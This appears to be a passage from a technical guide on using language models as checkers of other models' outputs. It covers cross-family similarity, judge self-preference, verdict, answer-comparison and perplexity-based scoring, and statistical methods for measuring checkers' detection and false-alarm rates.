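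Some of this may have little to do with model family. A strong model's own answers leave little to improve, while the answers it judges from other families include those of much weaker models, which have more errors to remove. Strong models also tend to check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that a separate self-check adds little when a model has already checked its work while answering.

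The family labels are also rough, because models with different brand names can descend from the same model. The DeepSeek models in this test are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1, so 17 of the 21 post-trained models descend from Qwen.

Lu and colleagues therefore also measured similarity directly. They compared solutions to the same questions for each pair among 12 models, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. But two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, so this correlation could partly reflect ability.

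Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate similarity from ability. They started from a measure of how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, corrected for chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity score is the excess over 82% divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A version of this score called CAPA also uses the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

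Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. When the researchers controlled for the marked model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

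The difference between families also appears in newer models. *Beyond Self-Checking* describes a system of nine frontier models that check one another's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It reports correlations of 0.77 between models of the same family and 0.54 between models of different families. The system pairs each generator with checkers that correlate weakly with it. It answered 52.15% of 1,369 questions correctly, 7.41 points more than the best single model. How much of that gain came from the pairing is unclear, because the system also used many more calls than one model answering alone. A correlation of 0.54 is still high enough that a checker from another family will miss many of the same errors.

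### Favouritism or lack of knowledge

A checker might accept a wrong answer from a model in the same family, as it might accept its own, because the text seems familiar or because the checker lacks the knowledge to spot the error. A checker from another family helps with the second problem only if it has more of that knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that judges favour answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose the better of two answers, neither of them the judge's own. They compared different judges on answers from the same family, so that a strong family would not look like a favoured one. In all four families, answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a sibling (another model in the same family) than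 from the other judges. Judges also found their siblings' text easier to predict, giving each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. Most of the questions were open-ended and judges picked the answer they preferred, so the figures do not measure how many outright errors a sibling would miss.

Lack of knowledge seems to matter more, at least when models judge their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much support judges gave their own answers when those answers were wrong or worse than the alternative. It then replaced each judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judges were favouring themselves, their support should have dropped sharply, but 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained across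 37,448 comparisons. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers 46.8% support, only 7.3 points more than it gave another model's. Some larger Qwen models showed a stronger self-preference (19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B), so the bias is real but much smaller than earlier studies suggested.

This fits how Lu and colleagues' gains varied by task. Checking helped most on the two mathematics sets (GSM8K and AIME), on Sudoku, and on 3SAT, a logic problem that involves finding true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A completed Sudoku, for example, can be checked by reading its rows, columns and boxes, which is far easier than solving it. Gains were lower on questions of common sense, social science and specialised natural science, where a checker needs roughly the same knowledge as the generator, and on matrix multiplication, where checking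 usually means repeating the calculation. For factual questions, it may therefore help more to give the checker a source text, as Cheung did with the employee handbook, than to look for a model that differs more from the generator.

### Adding a second reviewer

Song's experiment tested whether two different reviewers find more than two sessions with the same one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and, according to the logs, planted five errors in each, for 150 in total. There were ten kinds of review, four by Claude itself and six by outside models, and each ran three times on every artifact, making 900 sessions. These are the results for the four reviewers that worked from the same prompt, which contained the artifact but not the original request:

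| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

Recall is the share of planted errors that a review found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 is their harmonic mean, calculated here for each session and then averaged. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash is a conservative reviewer, with the lowest F1 of the four because it finds the fewest errors, but also the highest precision. When Flash was also given the original request, it had the highest precision (35.1%) and the lowest recall (20.0%) of all ten conditions.

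That could make it useful in a panel, but its flags are far from conclusive. About two thirds of its findings matched nothing that Claude had planted. Some of these may have been real defects that were already there, but Song's scoring counts them as false positives. Because every artifact contained errors, the experiment also can't measure how often it flags correct outputs.

In the first run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant, but much of it may be due to GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts with complete records, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the mixed pair's total from 85 to 87.

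Claude found 56 errors in that run and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected if their successes had been independent. The two models' findings still overlapped less than those from repeated sessions with one model. Averaged over all the runs, two Claude sessions shared 52.2% of the errors that either found, two GPT-5.4 sessions shared 59.3%, and a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46.1%.

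The kind of work mattered too. With the prompt used in the table, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (an F1 of 40.7% against 29.8%) but lower on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%), where all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. Song did not test these differences for significance, but Claude's higher score on code is a reason not to drop the same-model reviewer automatically.

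The study has serious limits. It used one generator, which planted the errors itself and might find them easier or harder to spot. The program that matched findings to errors could credit a finding that cited the right line but described a different problem, and nobody audited the matches. The program also compared wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered Claude's score because 20 of its 30 first-run reviews were in English. There is no raw model output for the Claude sessions, so nobody can verify those records. Song excluded one set of them because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The headline comparison used a favourable run. Across the runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.

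### Difference is no use without competence

A checker that flagged outputs at random would make very different mistakes from every other model but would be useless. To a lesser degree, Song's data show the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It shared only 36.5% of the errors that either it or Claude found, a smaller overlap than GPT-5.4 had with Claude, partly because Flash found so few errors. Goel and colleagues found, however, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so the most capable outside checker may share more of the generator's blind spots than a weaker one would.

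Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied checker competence in *Variation in Verification*, using each of 15 models as both generator and checker. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but the benefit depended on the problems' difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers accepted) levelled off at about 65% as checkers got stronger, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard language-reasoning problems, checkers did worse than guessing.

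Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. This fails when the checker's own solution is wrong, as it was in 39.1% of the false alarms the researchers examined on hard problems. Errors from stronger generators were also harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models are more closely related, which may have lowered the second figure, but nearly every checker caught a smaller share of errors as generators got stronger. This is consistent with Jain's finding that a weaker outside checker can make selection worse.

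Current models have this problem as well. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three siblings, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the same 90 patches to the Django web framework. Other AI agents had written the patches, and all of them passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. Even the best combination accepted 45% of the wrong patches. (For 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so the reviewers may be somewhat better than this.)

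A cheap model that performs poorly as a checker may only need a higher effort setting. Haiku, the cheapest model, caught 22% of the wrong patches at low effort and 49% at high effort, compared with 55% for Opus at high effort. A high-effort Haiku review cost about 8% as much as a medium-effort Opus review.

The rule for what counts as a flag can change the result even more. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python functions, then compared GPT-5.6 Terra with a stronger Anthropic model as checkers. Each checker read every function eight times and marked each finding as either blocking or advisory. The table gives the results when a function was flagged for one blocking finding in any reading, and when it was flagged for one finding of either kind.

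| Checker | What counts as a flag | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | A blocking finding | 30.0% | 16.0% | 14 |
| Stronger Anthropic model | A blocking finding | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 15 |
| Stronger Anthropic model | Any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 25 |

Under the first rule, the checker from the generator's own model family looks useless. Under the second, it beats the checker from a different family, because it had noticed many of the defects but marked them as advisory. Dong calls the second comparison exploratory. The two checkers also ran with different sampling settings, so the table cannot isolate the effect of family. It does show that misinterpreting a good checker's verdicts can lead someone to reject it.

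### A selection procedure

The first requirement for a checker is competence, which can be tested on outputs from the generator that people have already graded. Each candidate judges these outputs with the prompt and effort setting it would use in practice, and is dropped if its detection rate is not clearly higher than its false-alarm rate. With 50 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones, chance alone can shift the gap between the two rates by about 20 points, so a smaller gap is weak evidence of competence. If a candidate fails because it flags almost nothing, it is worth reading what it wrote before dropping it. The graded outputs should come from the actual job, since public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. Shen and colleagues found that Opus was more likely to accept wrong patches for a bug when it could recall the official fix.

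Among the candidates that pass, models from different families than the generator and each other are preferable, and it helps to look up what each was built from. Release dates also matter, because a checker older than the generator may often claim wrongly that a feature or tool does not exist. In Song's experiment, a keyword search attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 unmatched findings to the reviewer's own training, and 136 of those made this kind of claim.

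The remaining candidates should also catch different errors from each other. To test this, you can list the wrong outputs that each one flags and count how many the second adds to the first. A second run of the first checker would also add some, so that count needs a baseline. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gave the same code to models from two families, and each found problems that the other missed. But neither model reviewed the code twice, so the differences could have come from the models or from ordinary variation between runs. The baseline should be a repeat run of the better checker, and the comparison should count extra false alarms as well as extra detections. If adding the other checker helps no more than the repeat run, the cheaper option is the better choice.

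## Deciding what to ask the checkers for: verdicts, answers or surprise scores

Suppose someone asks a model what year the United States entered the Second World War and it answers 1942, when the right answer is 1941. A second model could help catch this mistake in three ways. You can show it the answer and ask whether it is correct. You can ask it the original question and compare the two answers. Or you can have it read the answer and record how much probability it gives to "1942". These methods differ in cost, the access to the checker they need and the tasks they suit.

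### Asking for a verdict

Any model can give a plain yes or no, even one available only through a company's API. The probability that the reply's first token is "yes" gives a finer score, but getting it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Both methods take little compute, because the checker reads the task and the answer and writes a single token.

Cheung used the finer score in the employee handbook test. A program splits the answer into sentences. Each small model receives the question, the source text and one sentence at a time, and gives a probability of "yes". Some models give high probabilities to nearly everything, so Cheung puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting each model's average and dividing by the spread of its scores. He then averages the two models' scores for each sentence and combines the sent
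ences with a harmonic mean (the number of sentences divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores).

The harmonic mean stops a good sentence from hiding a bad one. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. However, rescaling makes any score below a model's average negative, and the harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers. Cheung adjusts those scores without specifying how, so anyone copying the method has to choose a rule. Splitting by sentence also doesn't separate correct and incorrect claims within the same sentence, such as the right hours and wrong days in the partly correct answer about shop hours.

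The two models reached an F1 of 0.81 at telling correct answers from partly correct ones. That was 11% better than asking ChatGPT for a yes or no, and 6.6% better than asking Qwen2 about the whole answer at once. F1 here measures how well the method finds correct answers, and the test had as many correct answers as partly correct ones, so accepting every answer would score about 0.67. Cheung chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test data, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

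Gorbett and Jana got much worse verdicts in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. They asked open models with up to 8 billion parameters whether another model's answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes". On MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than guessing. On GSM8K it was 0.60, but that figure seems unstable, because they report two sets of GSM8K results for eight of the model pairs, and the two sets average 0.46 and 0.63.

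Cheung's checkers had an easier task because the wrong answers contradicted a text in the prompt. That may explain some of the difference, though the verdicts were no better on a version of TriviaQA that includes passages. A small model's "yes" can result more from a tendency to say yes than from the answer it is checking.

### Comparing answers

In the second method, the checker does the task itself. This needs only the checker's text, so it works with any model, but the checker has to write a full answer. If the answers are short, a program can test whether they match. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, this method worked far better than asking the same models for verdicts. Its AUROC was 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on GSM8K.

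Those figures come from pairs in which the checker was more accurate than the generator, often by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of the GSM8K problems right, so when it checks a much weaker model, its answers are almost an answer key. It would then be simpler to use Qwen's answers and drop the generator. But people who want cheap checkers usually have a strong generator and weaker checkers.

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the comparison has to be about meaning. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample several answers from the generator and from a few other models, turn each answer into an embedding and measure how similar the embeddings are. Let *A* be the average similarity among the generator's own answers, and *B* the average similarity between its answers and the other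 models' answers. Then

own uncertainty = 1 − *A*,

cross-model uncertainty = *A* − *B*,

total uncertainty = 1 − *B*.

The cross-model term measures how much more the generator agrees with itself than with the other models. Some invented numbers show how the terms behave:

| Generator's answers | *A* | *B* | Own uncertainty | Cross-model uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
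| Consistent and wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Varied and wrong | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

When the generator's answers vary, its own uncertainty already reveals the problem and the other models add little. When it makes a self-consistent error, only the cross-model term can separate the error from a right answer. This works because right answers match across models and wrong ones often differ. If the other models share the error, *B* is also high and the answer looks safe.

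Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers where the model's own uncertainty was lowest, wrong answers had significantly higher cross-model uncertainty than right ones. The difference shrank as the model's own uncertainty rose. Schemes that call a second model only when the first seems unsure therefore skip the cases where a second model helps most.

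With ten samples each, the total measure (two answers from each of five models) beat the generator's own uncertainty (ten answers from one model) on average on every task. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.73. The large gains on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and on German-to-English translation are less certain. The models got more than 90% of the items right on both tasks, so with 100 prompts per task, each AUROC depends on fewer than ten wrong answers.

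The cross-model term alone did worse than the generator's own uncertainty on most tasks, so it works better as an addition than as a replacement. Drawing more samples from the generator did not make up for leaving out the other models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, 20 samples from the generator gave an average AUROC of 0.77, while one sample from each of five models gave 0.89. The advantage on the same dataset was smaller in the main experiment (0.82 against 0.77).

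Loading five models in turn on one graphics card took 392 seconds in total, compared with 244 seconds for ten samples from a single model. On five cards, it took about 78 seconds.

### When many answers are acceptable

Two good summaries of an article can mention different facts, so their embeddings will differ and the method will count this as disagreement. On XSum, a summarisation test, the cross-model term had an average AUROC of 0.53. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the five models on that test, it was 0.31, so the term was usually higher for good summaries than for bad ones. The pattern was the same on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the five there, with an AUROC of 0.35. The term is high when a model disagrees with its checkers, even if the model is right and they are wrong.

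This is a serious worry for anyone who wants weak models to check a strong one, but it doesn't always happen. On TriviaQA, the total measure still did better than the generator's own uncertainty when the generator was Qwen2.5-32B and the other models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Across the tasks, the more the models tended to get the same questions right, rather than different ones, the more useful the cross-model term was (a correlation of 0.72 with AUROC). High disagreement across a whole dataset is therefore not a sign that the method will work well there, since it may only mean that the task allows many answers.

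You can avoid part of the problem by choosing what to compare. Hamidieh and colleagues compared whole GSM8K solutions, including the working, and their total measure scored 0.65. Two correct solutions can take different routes to the same number, so it makes more sense to compare only the final numbers. On TriviaQA, measuring similarity with a model that judges whether one answer implies the other, instead of with embeddings, raised the average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. For summaries, asking for a verdict on each claim against the source text avoids the problem, because you don't have to compare summaries with each other.

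### Measuring surprise

In the third method, the checker reads the question and the finished answer once, without writing anything, and you record the probabilities it gives at each position in the answer. You need a model that provides probabilities for text it did not write, which usually means an open model you run yourself. This method is the cheapest for long answers because reading a token costs much less than generating one.

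Gorbett and Jana calculate two scores from this single reading. Let an answer have *T* tokens, and let *p_t* be the probability the checker gives to the token that actually appears at position *t*, given the question and the earlier tokens. Cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp[−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p_T*) / *T*],

which is 1 if the checker was certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less likely. Cross-model entropy is

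CME = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H_T*) / *T*, where *H_t* = −Σ *q* log *q*.

The sum is over every token in the checker's vocabulary, and *q* is the probability of that token at position *t*. CMP measures how unlikely the answer was under the checker's predictions, and CME measures how uncertain its next-token predictions were.

Suppose the generator's answer is "It was 1942" and each word is one token. At the first position, the checker assigns a probability of 0.50 to "It" and 0.50 to one other token. At the second, it assigns 0.80 to "was" and 0.20 to one other token. At the third, it assigns 0.90 to "1941", 0.08 to "1940" and 0.02 to "1942".

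| Token | Probability | Entropy at that position |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| was | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1942 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

CMP is (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.02)^(−1/3), which is 5. CME is the average of the last column, or 0.52. If the answer had been "It was 1941", CMP would have been only 1.4, but CME would still have been 0.52. The entropy at each position depends only on the tokens before it, so changing the last token doesn't affect CME. If the answer is a single multiple-choice letter, CME doesn't depend on the answer at all and measures only how hard the question is for the checker.

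CMP has a different weakness, which is that unusual wording raises the score even when the answer is correct. Suppose the generator had written "Not until 1941", which is correct. If the checker gives 0.01 to "Not" and 0.90 to each of the other two tokens, CMP is again about 5, the same as for the wrong answer. Asking the generator for a fixed format, such as only a year, removes much of this problem.

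The next table compares these scores with the generator's own uncertainty, semantic entropy computed from ten generator samples, and the other two ways of using a checker. The figures are average AUROCs for pairs in which the checker was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
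| Generator's entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Generator's perplexity | 0.601 | 0.681 | 0.701 | 0.533 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Checker's verdict | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Checker's own answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |

CMP has a clear advantage only on MMLU, where it does about as well as having the checker answer the question. Answers there are single letters, so wording can hardly matter. On TriviaQA with passages, CME does better than the generator's own entropy, and CMP does worse. Without passages, the generator's entropy does better than both, and it doesn't need a second model.

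Neither score works well on GSM8K. One unlikely token has little effect on the score of a long solution. A token with a probability of 0.001 multiplies the CMP of a three-token answer by ten, but raises that of a 200-token solution by only 3.5%. Scoring only the final number did not help in a test with eight pairs (0.62, compared with 0.66 for the whole solution). The checker reads the faulty working first, which may lead it to expect the wrong total.

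Gorbett and Jana claim that a checker of the generator's size works if it comes from a different family. The MMLU results only partly support this, because models of the same size were not equally accurate. Qwen2.5-7B got 72% of the questions right, and the other models of about that size got 56% to 62%. When OLMo 7B checked Mistral 7B, both of which got 56%, CMP scored 0.58, lower than the 0.72 for Mistral's own entropy. Checkers from the generator's own family did well when they were much larger than the generator. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, higher than the scores for most pairs from different families.

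The experiments did not include a checker weaker than its generator. CMP also misses errors that both models make. With OLMo 7B as the generator and Llama 3 8B as the checker, average CMP on MMLU was nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong.

### Scoring one step at a time

All three methods can judge a finished answer. For long reasoning, the checkers can instead judge each step before the generator writes the next one. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The generator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes three candidates for the next step, and three judges score each candidate from 0 to 1. One judges whether the image supports the step, another whether the step follows from the earlier ones, and the third whether the step is relevant to the question.

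The method next adjusts the scores to allow for disagreement. If judge *i* gave a raw score *r_i*, its adjusted score is

*s_i* = (average of the other judges' adjusted scores + *λ_i* *r_i*) / (1 + *λ_i*),

where a larger *λ_i* keeps the score closer to the judge's original one. The values are 1.5 for the image judge, 1.0 for the logic judge and 0.8 for the relevance judge. The three equations have exactly one solution, which a computer finds almost instantly.

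A candidate passes if its adjusted scores average above 0.6 and their spread, the average distance from that average, is below 0.1. Raw scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their average is 0.71 but their spread is 0.11, so the candidate fails. Three raw scores of 0.7 have nearly the same average and pass. The method continues with the highest-scoring candidate that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest average minus spread.

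Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 66.31% to 70.15%, a gain of 3.84 points, and the largest gain on one benchmark was 5.95 points. Choosing among the three candidates at random gained 0.56 points. Choosing by the plain average of the judges' scores gained 2.39, and the treatment of disagreement added the remaining 1.45. When Sinha and colleagues used disagreement more crudely, by rejecting candidates whose raw scores varied a lot, accuracy was 67.65%, about a point lower than with the plain average.

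The procedure took 3.8 times as long as an ordinary answer. Writing three candidates accounts for 3.0 of that, and the nine scores add only 0.8 because each is just a few tokens long. The procedure also requires control over the generator, because you have to stop it after each step and choose how it continues.

Disagreement among these judges is a weak sign of error. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, 52% of rejected candidate steps came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 38% of accepted ones. The method rejected about 22% of candidates overall, which works out to roughly 28% of the steps from wrong solutions and 18% of those from right ones. The judges are three prompts for the same model that wrote the steps, so they probably share many of its blind spots. The same judges did improve generators from three other model families by 2.45 to 4.00 points on that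 benchmark. With smaller judges of 2 billion parameters, accuracy on 3DSRBench was 0.44 points lower than with no checking.

### Matching the method to the task

| Task | What to ask for | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary or answer based on a source text | A verdict on each sentence or claim | Text, plus token probabilities for a graded score |
| Maths or factual question with one short answer | The checkers' own final answers | Text only |
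| Longer answer with one correct meaning | Several models' answers, compared in meaning | Text only |
| Multiple-choice questions in bulk | Cross-model perplexity | The checker's probabilities for text it did not write |
| Short answer found in a passage, in bulk | Cross-model entropy | The checker's probabilities for text it did not write |
| Long reasoning that you can interrupt | Scores for each step | Text, plus control over how the generator continues |

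## Measuring how readily each checker flags

You can use the difference between a panel's conservative and aggressive checkers only if you know which are which. You can't infer this from a model's size, price or brand, so you have to measure each checker's detection and false-alarm rates on the real task. You collect outputs that people have labelled correct or wrong, have every checker judge all of them with the prompt and settings you will use in practice, and calculate both rates, with an interval for each to show the uncertainty due to chance.

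### Collecting the labelled outputs

When errors are rare, a random sample contains too few wrong outputs to measure the detection rate. You can add wrong outputs from elsewhere, since neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, but they should resemble the generator's real mistakes. For HALLMARK, a benchmark that tests how well checkers spot false citations, Kim and colleagues made most of the false citations by altering details of real ones. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of these but only 66% of those a language model had written.

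It also helps to decide what counts as wrong before labelling starts. About a quarter of HALLMARK's wrong citations point to real papers but get a detail wrong, such as the conference. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, don't count most such mistakes as hallucinated citations, so flagging one is a detection under HALLMARK's definition but usually a false alarm under ICML's.

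Even with a clear definition, people make labelling mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups independently decide whether an AI agent's work met each of 2,458 requirements. The groups agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The disagreement of about 10% is larger than the false-alarm rate of a good conservative checker, so one person's labels may not be accurate enough to measure that rate.

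Labelling mistakes can also favour checkers that flag more readily. Kim and colleagues found that they had labelled 27 real papers in their main test set as hallucinated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. These false alarms had counted as correct detections, which made Sonnet look better relative to Opus.

It also helps to count failed calls and "uncertain" replies separately. In one HALLMARK run, 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 calls failed. Its false-alarm rate on the citations it answered was 31.9%, compared with 62.3% on the main set, and the researchers attribute the apparent improvement to the missing answers.

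### How far to trust a measured rate

Suppose a checker flags 10 of 200 correct outputs. Its measured false-alarm rate is 5%, but another 200 outputs would probably give a different figure. The Clopper–Pearson method is a standard way to calculate an interval of true rates that could plausibly have produced this result. The lower limit is the rate at which 10 or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Here the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

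That range may look narrow, but it matters a lot when errors are rare. With a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, the precision formula from the first section gives:

| Correct outputs tested | False alarms | 95% interval for the false-alarm rate | Precision of a flag over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 43% to 17% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 33% to 22% |
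| 200 | 0 | 0% to 1.8% | 100% to 50% |

In the first row, a reviewer might find a real error in nearly half of the flags or in only one in six. The last row shows that even if a checker raises no false alarms in 200 tries, half of its flags could still be wrong.

The detection rate matters much less here. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, raising detection from 80% to 95% only raises precision from 25% to 28%. When errors are rare, it makes sense to spend most of the labelling effort on correct outputs, which are also easier to find. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labelled outputs.

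### How much checkers differ on one task

HALLMARK's main test set has 606 wrong citations and 513 correct ones, mostly of papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and no search tools. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in September 2026 and most of the other large models in May. The last three columns of the table apply each error profile to 10,000 citations, of which 200 (2%) are wrong and 9,800 are correct.

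| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged | Correct citations flagged | Precision of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% | 100 | 980 | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 183 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 153 | 2,234 | 6.4% |
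| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6% | 44.4% | 173 | 4,351 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 198 | 9,594 | 2.0% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply using odds. Before any checking, the odds that a citation is wrong are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the checker's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that ratio is about 9.5, so a flag raises the odds to roughly 1 to 5. For Sonnet the ratio is 5.7, which raises them to about 1 to 9. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it is 1.3, which raises them only to 1 to 38.

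The base rate doesn't appear in the ratio, so the checker with the most precise flags at a 2% base rate also has the most precise flags at 20%. But a low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee precise flags. Kim and colleagues also tested a program that mainly checks whether a citation's DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) exists. It had the lowest false-alarm rate (4.3%) but caught only 21.8% of the errors, so its precision at a 2% base rate is 9.4%, below Sonnet's.

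Precision alone isn't enough to choose a checker, either. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Sonnet would catch 88 more errors but flag 1,088 more correct citations, or about 12 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. The switch is worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm, but not if reviewers are already overworked. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a worse choice than Sonnet in either case, because it catches no more errors and raises over four times as many false alarms.

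The results for small models are discouraging for anyone building a cheap panel. All four Qwen3 models tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, flagged at least 94% of the correct citations, and their typical stated confidence was 95%. Their flags are therefore almost useless for telling wrong citations from correct ones. However, a low price doesn't always mean a high false-alarm rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the cheapest of the large models, at an estimated 38 cents per thousand citations, and among the language models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower false-alarm rate.

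### A different threshold or a different ability

Sonnet might catch more errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it is better at recognising them, or only because it flags on weaker evidence. If the two differ only in their thresholds for flagging, one checker with an adjustable threshold could replace both, but if one is better at recognising errors, adjusting the other's threshold will not make up the difference.

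One way to picture this comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Imagine that a checker gives every output a hidden suspicion score and flags everything above some threshold. The scores of correct outputs form a bell curve, and the scores of wrong outputs form another of the same width, further to the right. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Only greater ability moves the curves apart. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is

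separation = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. (Psychologists write this distance as *d*′.) A checker that flags at random has a separation of 0, whatever its threshold.

The gap between the two rates, used earlier to measure how good a checker is, depends on the checker's threshold as well as its ability. A checker with a separation of 2 catches about 48% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and about 84% at a false-alarm rate of 16%. The gap rises from 46 points to 68, although the checker's ability hasn't changed.

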